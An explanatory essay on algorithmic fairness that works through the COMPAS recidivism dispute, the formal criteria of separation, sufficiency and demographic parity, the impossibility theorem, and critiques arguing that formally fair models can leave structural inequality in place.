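# From Formal Fairness to Substantive Equality in Algorithmic Decision-Making

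## What is formal fairness, and how does it differ from substantive equality?

Algorithmic fairness is a research field, rooted mainly in computer science, that studies how predictive models treat different groups of people. Courts, lenders, schools, employers and welfare offices use such models to help decide whom to detain, lend to, admit, hire or investigate. Researchers in the field write down mathematical conditions for a fair decision, build models that meet them, and audit existing models against them. Nearly all of these conditions concern the *decision point*, the single moment when an institution decides whether to accept, detain or flag a person. *Formal fairness* is fairness defined this way, as a mathematical property of a model's inputs, outputs and errors at a decision point.

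The term "formal fairness" comes from an older distinction in law and philosophy. *Formal equality* is the principle that people with similar attributes at the time of a decision should be treated alike. *Substantive equality* is the aim of removing social hierarchies and the disadvantages they produce, which may require treating people differently. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) classified the usual method of algorithmic fairness as formal and called it "formal algorithmic fairness", which he meant as a criticism. Judging that criticism requires knowing the mathematical definitions of fairness and why they conflict.

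### From records to a decision

Developers build a predictive model from a table of past cases. Each row lists what the institution has on file about one person, such as age, income and earlier convictions. One column, the *target label*, records what happened to that person afterwards, such as rearrest, default or medical cost. This is the outcome developers train the model to predict. A learning algorithm searches the table for patterns that connect the other columns to the label and produces a rule for scoring new people.

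*Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, describes the ideal score as a statistical lookup table. For every combination of features, it gives the share of people with those features who had the outcome. This is written P(Y = 1 | X = x), the probability that the outcome Y occurs (Y = 1) given that the features X have the values x. A score of 0.3 therefore means that about three in ten people with the same features will have the outcome, but it does not show which ones.

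A score becomes a decision when somebody picks a threshold and treats the people above it differently from the people below. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If both kinds are equally bad, the threshold should be one half, which produces the fewest errors. If a lender loses six times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one, a ratio that Barocas and colleagues use for illustration, it makes sense to approve only applicants whose chance of repaying is above six in seven, or about 86%. In a courtroom, the score is less tightly tied to the decision, because a judge sees the score and then decides.

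Once outcomes are known, each person falls into one of four categories, depending on whether the model flagged them and whether the outcome occurred. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flagged. The *false negative rate*, or miss rate, is the share of people with the outcome whom the model did not flag. *Precision*, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of flagged people who turn out to have the outcome. The *base rate* is the share of a whole group that has the outcome, regardless of whom the model flags. Much of the difficulty described below arises because base rates differ between groups.

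All of these quantities depend on the label. If the label is rearrest, someone who reoffends but is never caught counts as a negative, and a correct prediction that they would reoffend counts as a false positive.

The simplest way to try to make a model fair, deleting race, sex and similar columns from its data, does not work well. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this "fairness through unawareness" and attribute its failure to redundant encodings, which means that the deleted feature can be inferred from the remaining ones. Barocas and colleagues give the example of web browsing, where a visit to a single site reveals very little about a person's gender but a long browsing history can reveal it fairly accurately. Researchers therefore compare a model's results across groups. Many of them were drawn to the subject by a case about people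 awaiting trial in Florida.

### The COMPAS dispute

The dispute began in May 2016, when the American news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation into COMPAS, a risk-assessment program that the company Northpointe sold to courts. According to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*, COMPAS draws on 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records, and Northpointe did not disclose the exact calculation. Each defendant receives a score from 1 to 10, which Northpointe labels low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) or high (8 to 10). Broward County used the scores mainly in deciding whether to release defendants before trial.

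ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the reporters' method. Through a public records request, they obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 pretrial cases and matched these to court and jail records by name and date of birth. They used a new arrest within two years as the target label, in line with Northpointe's guide for practitioners, and left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. They counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk". They believed they had two full years of follow-up for 7,214 people, and the Black and white defendants in that group compare as follows.

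| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the file | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Share with a higher-risk rating | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% (805 of 1,795) | 23.5% (349 of 1,488) |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision of a higher-risk rating | 63% | 59% |

COMPAS had given a higher-risk rating to nearly half of the Black defendants who were not arrested again, compared with under a quarter of the white defendants who were not. It made the opposite error more often for white defendants, giving a low rating to almost half of those who were arrested again. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black defendants.

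Northpointe replied that ProPublica had picked the wrong measure. A judge wants to know what a rating implies about a particular defendant, and a higher-risk rating implied much the same thing for both groups, as the last row of the table shows. The company called the gap in false positive rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups with different distributions of scores. ProPublica accepted that one would expect more high ratings in a group with more arrests, but it considered the question from the defendant's perspective. A defendant who is not going to reoffend cares more about the chance of being wrongly labeled than about whether ratings are equally precise on average, and that chance was about twice as high for Black defendants.

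*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reporters had assembled the two-year file incorrectly, leaving too large a share of recidivists in it. Correcting the mistake lowers the overall recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and changes the precision figures. The false positive and false negative rates barely change, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. The finding also does not depend on grouping medium and high scores together, since *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found large gaps in both error rates at the stricter cut-off that some critics had preferred. ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed far more about which figure measures fairness than about the figures themselves.

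### The three fairness criteria

Each side's test is an instance of a more general definition. Here, A is a person's group, R is the score, and Ŷ is the model's yes-or-no output, where Ŷ = 1 means a flag.

*Separation*, the standard behind ProPublica's charge, holds when all groups have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. For any two groups a and b:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

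P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = b)

Hardt and colleagues proposed this condition in October 2016 as *equalised odds*, and Chouldechova calls it error rate balance. Hardt and colleagues also proposed a weaker version, *equal opportunity*, which applies only to people with the desirable outcome. In lending, it requires that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan whatever their group. They argue for equal error rates partly because of the incentives they create. Without the constraint, a lender's poor predictions for a minority harm its members, who are wrongly refused loans. With it, the lender loses money instead and can reduce its losses by collecting better data.

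*Sufficiency* is the standard behind Northpointe's defence. It holds when the same prediction implies the same chance of the outcome in every group. For every score r:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b)

Sufficiency requires that a COMPAS score of 7 carry the same chance of rearrest in every group. Two related criteria are common in the literature. *Calibration* within groups adds that the score can be read as a probability, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 in any group have the outcome. *Predictive parity* requires equal precision across groups, meaning that flagged people have the same chance of the outcome in every group. It is weaker than sufficiency, which for a yes-or-no output requires the same of unflagged people. A calibrated score does not guarantee predictive parity. Chouldechova points out that the scores above a threshold can be distributed differently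 across groups, so flagged people in one group may mostly score just above the threshold while those in another score well above it.

Developers seldom need to do anything extra to achieve sufficiency. A score that predicts as well as the data allow is calibrated in every group, and Barocas and colleagues report that ordinary training gets close to this, provided the model can infer group membership from the features. They add that requiring sufficiency would therefore change little about current practice. A vendor that presents sufficiency as an achievement may have done no more than ordinary training.

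*Demographic parity* holds when the rate of favourable decisions, and so also the rate of flags, is the same in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

This formula does not include the outcome Y. Hardt and colleagues, building on earlier work by Dwork and others, see two serious flaws in this omission. A firm could select carefully in one group and carelessly in another and still pass, as long as it selected the same percentage of each. And wherever base rates differ, a model that predicted every outcome correctly would fail, although in their view such a model "can hardly be considered discriminatory." Critics of formal fairness dispute this last claim. Chouldechova considers demographic parity well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predictions of recidivism. COMPAS, at 59% against 35%, was far from satisfying it.

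These criteria are older than the dispute over COMPAS. Barocas and colleagues trace them to educational testing in the 1960s and 1970s, when American psychologists asked whether admission and employment tests were fair to Black candidates. A test meets T. Anne Cleary's criterion from that period if knowing a candidate's group does not help a linear model predict the outcome from the test score. Any test that satisfies sufficiency also meets this criterion. Einhorn and Bass proposed equal precision in 1971. COMPAS brought the criteria to wide attention because it was a public system in use that met one of them and failed another.

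### A worked example

The conflict also arises in a simple example with two groups of 1,000 people, so it has little to do with the particulars of COMPAS. In group a, 400 people will have the outcome, and in group b, 200 will. The model flags 400 people in group a and 200 in group b, and in each group half of those flagged will have the outcome.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| People who will have the outcome | 400 | 200 |
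| People who will not | 600 | 800 |
| Correct flags | 200 | 100 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 100 |
| Misses | 200 | 100 |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| Miss rate | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 33.3% | 12.5% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the model misses the same fraction of the people who will have the outcome. But among people who will not have the outcome, it wrongly flags one in three in group a and one in eight in group b. These rates differ because group a has twice as many flags, and therefore twice as many wrong ones, but fewer people who will not have the outcome.

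Chouldechova's paper contains an identity that ties the four quantities together. With p for the base rate, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

It follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN have the outcome, and the model flags a fraction 1 − FNR of them, which gives pN(1 − FNR) correct flags. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, where PPV is the precision. If three quarters of flags are correct, for example, there is one wrong flag for every three correct ones. Multiplying this ratio by the number of correct flags gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate, and N cancels.

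The identity gives a false positive rate of 0.4/0.6 × 1 × 0.5 = 33.3% for group a and 0.2/0.8 × 1 × 0.5 = 12.5% for group b. Only p/(1 − p), the odds of the outcome in the group, differs between the two calculations. When precision and miss rate are the same across groups, false positive rates must be proportional to those odds, however the model is designed.

Matching the false positive rates means that either the miss rates or the precision must differ between the groups. Suppose the designers lower group a's false positive rate to 12.5% and keep precision at 50%. By the identity, the model can then catch only 75 of the 400 people it should flag, and the miss rate in group a rises to 81%. If they instead hold the miss rate at 50%, they must cut the wrong flags in group a from 200 to 75, which would take a model much better at telling members of that group apart. Precision in group a would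 then be 73%, and a flag would no longer mean the same thing in the two groups.

The example satisfies predictive parity, which is the only condition the identity depends on. It does not fully satisfy sufficiency, because an unflagged person has a one-in-three chance of the outcome in group a but a one-in-eight chance in group b. The COMPAS ratings have a milder form of the same defect. In ProPublica's data, 65% of Black defendants with a low rating had no new arrest, compared with 71% of white defendants.

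Putting the COMPAS figures into the identity shows that some, but not all, of the disparity ProPublica found was unavoidable. The odds of rearrest in the data were 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. Even if precision and miss rates had been identical for both groups, that difference would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, chiefly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who were rearrested.

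How much a gap in false positive rates matters depends on what a high-risk rating leads to. Chouldechova considers a deliberately crude sentencing policy in which everyone rated high-risk gets a long penalty and everyone else a short one. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average penalty then differs between two groups by the gap in their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the long and short penalties. If the long penalty were a year longer, the COMPAS rates would give Black defendants who would not have reoffended an average of two and a half months more than their white counterparts. If a high rating instead led to a place in a support programme, the same defendants would get more help. Chouldechova warns at the outset that fairness is a social and ethical concept, and that an instrument can meet a statistical criterion and still do disproportionate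 harm, depending on how and where people use it.

### The impossibility result

The example illustrates the *impossibility of fairness*, the result that an imperfect model cannot satisfy both separation and sufficiency when base rates differ between groups. Chouldechova proved a version for yes-or-no flags, which follows directly from the identity. If two groups have equal precision but different base rates, they cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

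Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version for scores, using three conditions. The score must be calibrated within each group. The average score among people who have the outcome must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score among people who do not. The two conditions on averages extend separation from flags to scores.

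A few lines of algebra show why the conditions clash. Let s₁ be the average score of people with the outcome and s₀ the average score of people without it, each the same in both groups. Calibration makes the average score of a whole group equal to its base rate p. Hence

p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₀ = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)·s₀ = p·(1 − s₁).

If s₁ is less than 1, dividing gives s₀/(1 − s₁) = p/(1 − p). The left side is the same for both groups, but the right side is the odds of the outcome, which differ between the groups. The original equation can therefore hold for both groups only if s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0, which means everyone with the outcome has a score of 1 and everyone without it has a score of 0.

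That is the first of the two exceptions, perfect prediction. The second is equal base rates, which make it possible to meet all three conditions but do not guarantee that a given model will. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that it is possible by giving every person the same score, which meets all three conditions but is useless for telling people apart. They also show that a score can roughly satisfy the conditions only when prediction is roughly perfect or base rates are roughly equal. The proof does not depend on how the scores were produced, so it applies to a panel of human experts as well as to an algorithm.

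Barocas and colleagues prove that demographic parity and sufficiency cannot both hold when base rates differ between groups. Demographic parity and separation cannot both hold either, if the outcome is binary and the score carries any information about it. So when groups differ in the recorded outcome, a useful but imperfect model can satisfy at most one of the three criteria.

ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reports that four groups of researchers had independently reached the impossibility result by the end of 2016. Kleinberg told the reporters that the work had started as an attempt at a repair. The article also describes what choosing separation would look like in Broward County. Chouldechova reinterpreted the COMPAS scores so that they were wrong equally often about Black and white defendants, though the county had not changed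 how it used the scores. Under her reinterpretation, the precision of a high-risk rating stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants, so the same rating now stood for different risks.

The theorem does not determine which criterion to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues expressly decline to recommend one. Many have treated the choice as a trade-off and looked for the best balance. Green instead asks why the choice arises at all, which leads back to the older argument about equality.

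### Formal and substantive equality

The formal principle of equality goes back to Aristotle and is usually summarized as "treat like cases as like". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) adds that the principle is empty until someone specifies in which respects two cases must be alike. Aristotle's own version could allow much inequality, because he held that people should receive shares in proportion to what they are due but left open who is due what.

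Formal equality requires treating like people alike, and separation and sufficiency define "alike" differently. Under separation, two people are alike if they will have the same outcome, while under sufficiency they are alike if they are equally likely to have it, given their scores. On this reading, ProPublica and Northpointe were both appealing to formal equality, and the impossibility result shows that two reasonable definitions of "alike" can conflict. Journalists used separation to expose a racial disparity, but that does not make it the socially ambitious option, because a model can satisfy separation fully while flagging far more people in one group than in the other.

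Applied to opportunity, the formal principle usually takes the form of a contest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* describes a formal version in which desirable positions are open to all applicants and go to the best qualified, or to the winners of a fair competition. The legal scholar Joseph Fishkin calls this "the fair contest". Its main attraction is that it rules out favouritism and prejudice during selection. But Fishkin (2014), in *What Is Equal Opportunity*, finds it "profoundly unsatisfying" as a complete account of equal opportunity. Green illustrates why with college admissions in the United States. A college meets the formal standard if it ranks all applicants by grades and test scores, measures these accurately and treats equal records equally. If Black applicants went to worse schools because of racial inequality in education, the college will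 keep admitting fewer of them while still meeting that standard.

The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon (2011) argues in *Substantive Equality* that formal equality's rule of "likes alike, unlikes unalike" grows weaker as inequality gets worse, because severe inequality makes people unlike. One of her examples is a 1971 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down an Idaho law that preferred men over women as administrators of estates. On her reading, the law fell because by then women could be presumed to be reasonably educated in business matters. If Idaho had kept all its women illiterate, the need for equality would have been greater, yet the Court would have upheld the law as a rational reflection of the facts. MacKinnon (2020) concludes more generally that formal equality cannot produce social equality where social inequality already exists.

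MacKinnon's model for an alternative comes from Canada's Supreme Court, which, on her account, replaced the Aristotelian formula with a test of historical disadvantage in *Andrews v. Law Society of British Columbia* (1989). A court applying such a test asks whether the disputed rule or practice is part of an inequality that existed before the case. It does not look for an intention to discriminate, since most inequality is not intentional. For MacKinnon, this approach rests on the claim that inequality is a ranking of social groups as higher and lower, and that gaps in pay, safety or respect are consequences and signs of the ranking. People can disagree about where such rankings exist and how they work, and MacKinnon accepts that the substance of inequality is open to discussion.

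This also separates substantive equality from demographic parity, the criterion that most resembles it. Both concern how groups fare. But demographic parity compares two percentages, and the result is the same whether the group with the lower rate has long been subordinated or long been dominant. MacKinnon similarly criticizes the American law of disparate impact, which concerns neutral rules with unequal effects, saying it reduces to "a nose-counting exercise". A numerical gap may indicate that something is wrong without showing what it is.

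In Broward County, all the formal criteria can be checked by counting true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives for each race. Assessing substantive equality requires other evidence about why Black defendants in the county had a higher rate of new arrests, how pretrial detention affected the people the scores helped to detain, and whether using the scores improved or worsened Black residents' position relative to white residents.

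## Why can a formally fair procedure leave structural inequality in place?

The formal criteria do not account for why groups have different outcomes or what happens to people after the decision. Critics argue that a procedure can therefore meet such a criterion and still leave in place *structural injustice*, meaning social processes that put whole groups at systematic risk of domination or deprivation. Some critics go further and claim that relying on the criteria helps to preserve the injustice, but there is much less evidence for this claim.

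### Green's diagnosis

Green develops his argument from pretrial detention in the United States, starting with two factual premises. The first is that Black defendants are at higher risk of reoffending than white defendants because past and present discrimination has created social conditions that make crime more likely. The second is that courts respond to high risk by detaining people. Detention takes away a defendant's freedom, makes a conviction more likely and reduces the chance of a job afterwards. A group that has already suffered injustice is therefore more often high risk, which is the attribute courts penalise, and the penalty adds to its disadvantage. The formulas for separation and sufficiency represent neither the injustice behind the difference in risk nor the harm detention does.

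Critics of risk scores often say that arrest records exaggerate the risk of Black defendants because police enforce the law unevenly. Green accepts that this bias exists but holds that a real difference in risk would remain without it, and that oppression, not inherent criminality, explains that difference. His argument would therefore hold even if the data were free of measurement bias. It depends, however, on a causal claim about crime, for which he relies on existing research. Someone who explains the difference in another way could agree that the procedure perpetuates a disparity but deny that the disparity is unjust.

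A little algebra shows how the disparity gets through. Suppose a model satisfies separation, so that in both groups it flags a share t of the people who will have the outcome and a share f of the people who will not. In a group with base rate p, it flags this share of people:

p·t + (1 − p)·f

Subtracting one group's figure from the other's gives:

gap in flags = gap in base rates × (t − f)

A model can have identical error rates for two groups and still flag one group more often. For example, a model might flag 70% of the people who will have the outcome and 20% of those who will not. If the base rate is 40% in one group and 20% in the other, it flags 40% of the first group and 30% of the second. Any useful model flags a larger share of the people who will have the outcome than of those who will not, so the group with the higher base rate is always flagged at a higher rate. The more accurate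 the model, the closer the gap in flag rates comes to the gap in base rates. If each flag means a month in jail, a thousand people in the first group spend 400 months there, compared with 300 for a thousand people in the second. Green cites research finding that detention makes people more likely to offend in the long run. Where that holds, the extra flags widen the gap in base rates, and developers will train the next model on data that reflects the wider gap.

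### Two replies to the impossibility result

Separation and sufficiency conflict when base rates differ. Green describes two common responses to this conflict and rejects both.

The *fair contest response*, named after Fishkin's term, is to choose sufficiency as the criterion of fairness. Northpointe and several academics gave this response in the debate over COMPAS. They held that a court should judge defendants only by how likely they are to reoffend, that a tool is biased if it misstates that likelihood, and that the remedy for bias is better prediction. Green objects to Northpointe's statement that the groups "happen to have different distributions of scores" because treating risk as a neutral fact about individuals hides the discrimination that he thinks produced much of the difference. The response also leaves out whether detaining high-risk people is justifiable. Green argues that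 courts using even a perfect predictor would detain Black defendants at a higher rate.

Supporters of the *formalism response* consider several fairness criteria, measure how much of one a court must give up to get more of another, and leave the choice to policymakers. Green replies that this offers a choice between two limited options. Separation permits a disparity in outcomes, as the algebra above shows, and achieving it by setting a higher risk threshold for Black defendants would in many cases violate American law against treating people differently by race. More broadly, he objects that the analysis assumes a court can only release or detain a defendant. A county could also stop detaining people for minor charges, or respond to high risk with material support, but an analysis of tradeoffs between error rates includes neither policy.

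This is a fair description of much of the technical literature, but measuring the trade-offs need not obstruct wider reform. A county could calculate them for serious charges and abolish detention for minor ones. Green believes that in practice risk assessments make detention look legitimate and hinder less punitive alternatives. He supports this claim about politics by citing earlier critical work, but he does not compare courts that adopted such tools with courts that did not.

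### What parity measures leave out

Other critics reach similar conclusions. Selbst and colleagues (2019) are often cited for the view that mathematical definitions of fairness leave out the social context that gives fairness its meaning. Hoffmann (2019) traces the problem to habits that fairness research shares with broader discussions of discrimination. Green summarizes these habits as a focus on bad actors, on one form of disadvantage at a time, and on a limited set of goods. Checking race and gender separately can miss disparities where the two overlap. A model can have equal error rates for Black and white people, and for women and men, while making far more mistakes about Black women than about anyone else.

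*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) gives the most detailed account of what the measures omit. It draws on the distinction in political philosophy between *ideal* and *non-ideal theory*. Ideal theorists describe a just world and judge the actual world by how far it falls short. Non-ideal theorists start from a particular injustice and look for its causes, for remedies that would work, and for the people responsible for carrying them out. Fazelpour and Lipton see algorithmic fairness as ideal theory on a small scale. Researchers pick an ideal, such as group membership making no difference to decisions, express it as an equation between groups, and adjust the model until the equation nearly holds.

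A simple version of demographic parity does not account for how a gap between groups arose. In American higher education, both the gap between East Asian and white students and the gap between Black and white students violate it. Fazelpour and Lipton point out that East Asian students are ahead despite a history of discrimination against them, while Black students are behind because of such a history. A university that adjusted admissions to close both gaps would be treating them as the same problem.

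Closing a gap can also harm some of the people it is supposed to help. Fazelpour and Lipton describe a 2018 experiment by Lipton and two colleagues that used data on graduate admissions to a computer science programme. The model had to achieve demographic parity between women and men without access to applicants' gender. It did so by favouring applicants whose files suggested they were women, such as those in human-computer interaction, a subfield women chose more often. This put women at a disadvantage if they applied to work in subfields with fewer women, such as machine learning. The experiment is stronger evidence than a thought experiment because it used real applications. But a model with access to gender would not have needed these proxies, so the result counts mainly against combining parity with blindness to gender.

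Parity measures also miss wrongs that involve no comparison between groups. Fazelpour and Lipton imagine a judge who denies parole to everyone, whatever the facts of each case. The judge satisfies demographic parity and separation, since every group has the same rates. The prisoners can still complain that the judge ignored their rights.

The fairness criteria in the impossibility result involve people's features, their groups, their outcomes and the model's predictions. An institution that uses a model controls only the predictions, while a whole society has shaped the rest. Fazelpour and Lipton therefore take the theorem to show that no single decision-maker can end every disparity at once by changing its predictions, not that fairness is impossible.

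*Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (Kasirzadeh, 2022) argues that most fairness metrics belong to theories of distributive justice, which concern how institutions distribute benefits and burdens, such as loans, jobs or accurate predictions. Kasirzadeh contrasts these theories with the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's account of structural injustice, in which the harm results from many people and institutions pursuing their own goals, "for the most part within the limits of accepted rules and norms." There may be nobody to blame for this harm and no particular good to redistribute.

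Kasirzadeh gives the example of Mandy, a low-paid single mother of two in a city where the growth of a large technology company has pushed up housing costs. Mandy's landlord evicts her to renovate and charge more, and every other landlord is doing much the same. She applies for a loan through an algorithm that the company runs and that complies with an equal opportunity metric, and she receives the largest loan available. The company announces that it has put social justice into practice. Rents stay the same, and Kasirzadeh expects Mandy to end up deep in debt.

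The case is invented, and it is persuasive partly because of its unhappy ending. A lender that tracked repayment would notice if people like Mandy could not repay, so a broader check on the loans would detect that part of the harm. The rents are a better example of Kasirzadeh's point, because no way of dividing loans among the applicants will lower them.

### Why equal error rates can do harm

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) made the best-known statistical objection to equal error rates in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. They argued that designing algorithms to meet popular fairness criteria can hurt the groups the criteria are meant to protect. They also doubt that a formula can define fairness. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) expanded the paper under the same title.

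Corbett-Davies and colleagues use diabetes screening as their main example. They draw on survey data from about 15,000 American adults to estimate each person's risk from age, body mass index and race. In these data, 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans have the disease. If doctors offered a blood test to everyone whose risk is at least 1.5%, a threshold taken from earlier medical research, they would screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans, which violates demographic parity. Among people without diabetes, they would screen 79% and 67%, which violates separation. Doctors could screen 75% of each group by raising the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1% for white Americans. But both groups would be worse off, because some Asian Americans at relatively high risk would miss a useful test and some white Americans at very low risk would have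 a pointless one.

The underlying problem is called *inframarginality*. Whether a rule applies the same standard to everyone depends on how it treats people at the threshold. An error rate also averages over people far from the threshold, so it depends on how risk is distributed within each group. When those distributions differ, a single threshold will usually produce different error rates across groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that for almost every set of group risk distributions, no policy that maximises utility satisfies demographic parity or equal false positive rates. A gap in error rates is therefore weak evidence of a double standard.

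Ignoring group membership can also cause harm. COMPAS does not consider gender, and in Broward County women with a score of seven reoffended about 55% of the time, compared with 65% for men with the same score, so a court that treats women and men with that score alike holds women to a stricter standard.

Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to estimate risk as accurately as possible, using protected attributes where these improve accuracy, and then to treat equally risky people alike. One of their conditions is that the outcome must be well measured. Arrests for minor drug offences do not meet this condition, because police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same conduct. They also accept that a single risk threshold is not always best. A bank, for example, might distribute wealth more fairly over time by applying different lending standards to different groups.

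This is a strong case against requiring equal error rates everywhere, but not against Green's argument, since he does not recommend them either. His second premise also does not hold in the diabetes example, where a flag leads to a test that benefits the person flagged and there are enough tests for everyone. Pretrial detention harms the defendant to protect other people. A threshold that maximises total welfare can still place most of that harm on one group, and whether it should is a moral question that the theorem does not settle.

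The 2023 paper moves closer to the critics' position. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that for problems with competing goals, such as college admissions, several formal criteria would produce a less diverse and less academically prepared class than a policy designed for those two goals would. In their example, a criterion that tries to remove every causal effect of race would require the college to admit all applicants with the same probability. They conclude that designers should judge an algorithm by its consequences in the setting where people will use it. Green also judges algorithms by their consequences, but he also considers policies that would change the applicants' schooling or make a college degree matter less.

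### Algorithms compared with human judgement

A different defence compares algorithms with the people who would usually make the same decisions. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that algorithms make discrimination easier to prove. A manager accused of discrimination may lie, or may not know why one applicant seemed better than another. Eye-tracking research suggests that recruiters spend about six seconds on a résumé. With an algorithm, investigators can change one feature of an application and see whether the prediction changes. They can also inspect the training data and find out which outcome the designers chose to predict.

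Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a police department that could train a hiring model to predict either how many arrests an officer will make or how well the officer will get on with local people. The choice of outcome matters a great deal because the department would hire different officers under each model. When people make the decisions, a preference for one kind of officer can stay unstated for years, but the designer of a model has to write it down.

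Kleinberg and colleagues also argue that a model can be used to measure a policy's trade-offs. If admitting more minority students to an elite college would lower average first-year grades, because those students went to worse schools, the college can calculate the drop and decide whether to accept it. In some cases a better model could reduce the trade-off. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research on New York, where judges could in principle jail 42% fewer defendants before trial with no increase in crime if they detained the riskiest people first. Black and Hispanic people made up nine in ten of those in jail, so they would gain most. The 42% figure is an estimate, and it assumes that judges would act on the better predictions.

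All of this depends on proper records. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require organisations to keep their training data and make it available for examination. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now.

Green's diagnosis also applies to human decisions. A judge with no risk score still faces defendants whose circumstances reflect past injustice, and can still send them to jail. Both of Green's premises therefore hold without the algorithm, which makes the comparison with human judgement relevant. He calls that comparison incomplete because reformers have options beyond a flawed algorithm and the status quo.

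Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge the limit that concerns Green. They imagine a firm whose hostile workplace makes women less productive there than men. A model trained on the firm's records can predict how well women do in that workplace, but not how well they would do if the firm changed it. Likewise, once an investigator has identified how much of a disparity comes from the chosen outcome, the available data or the training procedure, the rest may come from structural disadvantage outside the decision. Such an audit could even help Green by showing how much of the disparity would remain under a better procedure.

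### Fair procedure and just distribution

In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, Hinsch (2026) defends a formal criterion while accepting most of what the critics say about inequality. He argues that the one formal test of procedural fairness is whether predictions are equally reliable for every group. This means a flag should be correct equally often in each group, and so should the absence of a flag. In 2023 he favoured a measure based on error rates, but he now considers that a mistake.

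Hinsch first argues that the relevant risk of error depends on what the decision-maker knows. A false positive rate describes people who turn out not to have the outcome, but a bank deciding on a loan does not yet know who those people are. It knows only the prediction, so the relevant risk is the share of flagged applicants whom the model flagged wrongly. The same argument applies to ProPublica's appeal to the defendant who will not reoffend. In Hinsch's example, an airline passenger who knows he is not carrying a bomb can work out his risk of a false alarm from the false positive rate. The security staff cannot rely on his word, however, and Hinsch denies that they must always treat people according to what those people know about themselves.

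Hinsch also argues that equal error rates are ambiguous, because they can arise when a difference in base rates cancels out a difference in reliability. In the example above, the base rates are 40% and 20% and the error rates are identical, but 70% of the flags are correct in one group and about 47% in the other. He concludes that error rates reveal bias only when considered together with predictive values.

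Hinsch argues that unequal error rates raise questions of distributive justice, which he treats as a separate requirement from procedural fairness. This requirement has two parts. The burdens on individuals must be proportionate, and a low credit rating does far more damage to a poor person than to a well-paid professional. The burdens must also fit into a just distribution across society as a whole. Hinsch accepts that fair procedures can produce unjust structural inequalities, and that correcting these may take redistribution. He denies only that such results make the procedure itself unfair, since in his view a group cannot be treated unfairly if none of its members has been.

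A procedure can meet Hinsch's criterion of equal predictive values and still discriminate deliberately. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to avoid lending to minority applicants, so it scores people by neighbourhood alone and ignores their income and credit history. As long as majority and minority applicants in the same neighbourhood default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated for both groups. If there are only two kinds of neighbourhood and the bank rejects everyone from the riskier kind, its decisions also have equal predictive values, even though it is turning away creditworthy people on purpose. Hinsch can reply that a fair procedure must also predict reasonably well, and that judging people on too little information is itself somewhat unfair. But then equal predictive values are not enough to show that a procedure is free of discrimination. Inframarginality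 is a problem for his test as well, because precision is also an average over everyone above the threshold.

He is right that critics who base their account of discrimination on group disadvantage need some way to tell which inequalities between groups are unjust, or the account is circular. Green admits that there is no neutral test for this and that people will disagree about where social hierarchies exist. He proposes giving disadvantaged communities a significant voice in deciding, but this is a political solution and will not persuade everyone.

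### What a formal test can certify

The critique limits what formal criteria can certify, but they remain useful as measurements. COMPAS made different errors about Black and white defendants, which reporters discovered by counting them. The critics mostly accept that formal criteria can measure such disparities. Fazelpour and Lipton call many of the metrics useful diagnostics, Kasirzadeh regards distributive and structural justice as complementary, and Green would reserve formal methods for cases where the data do not reflect a social hierarchy and the decision does not deepen one.

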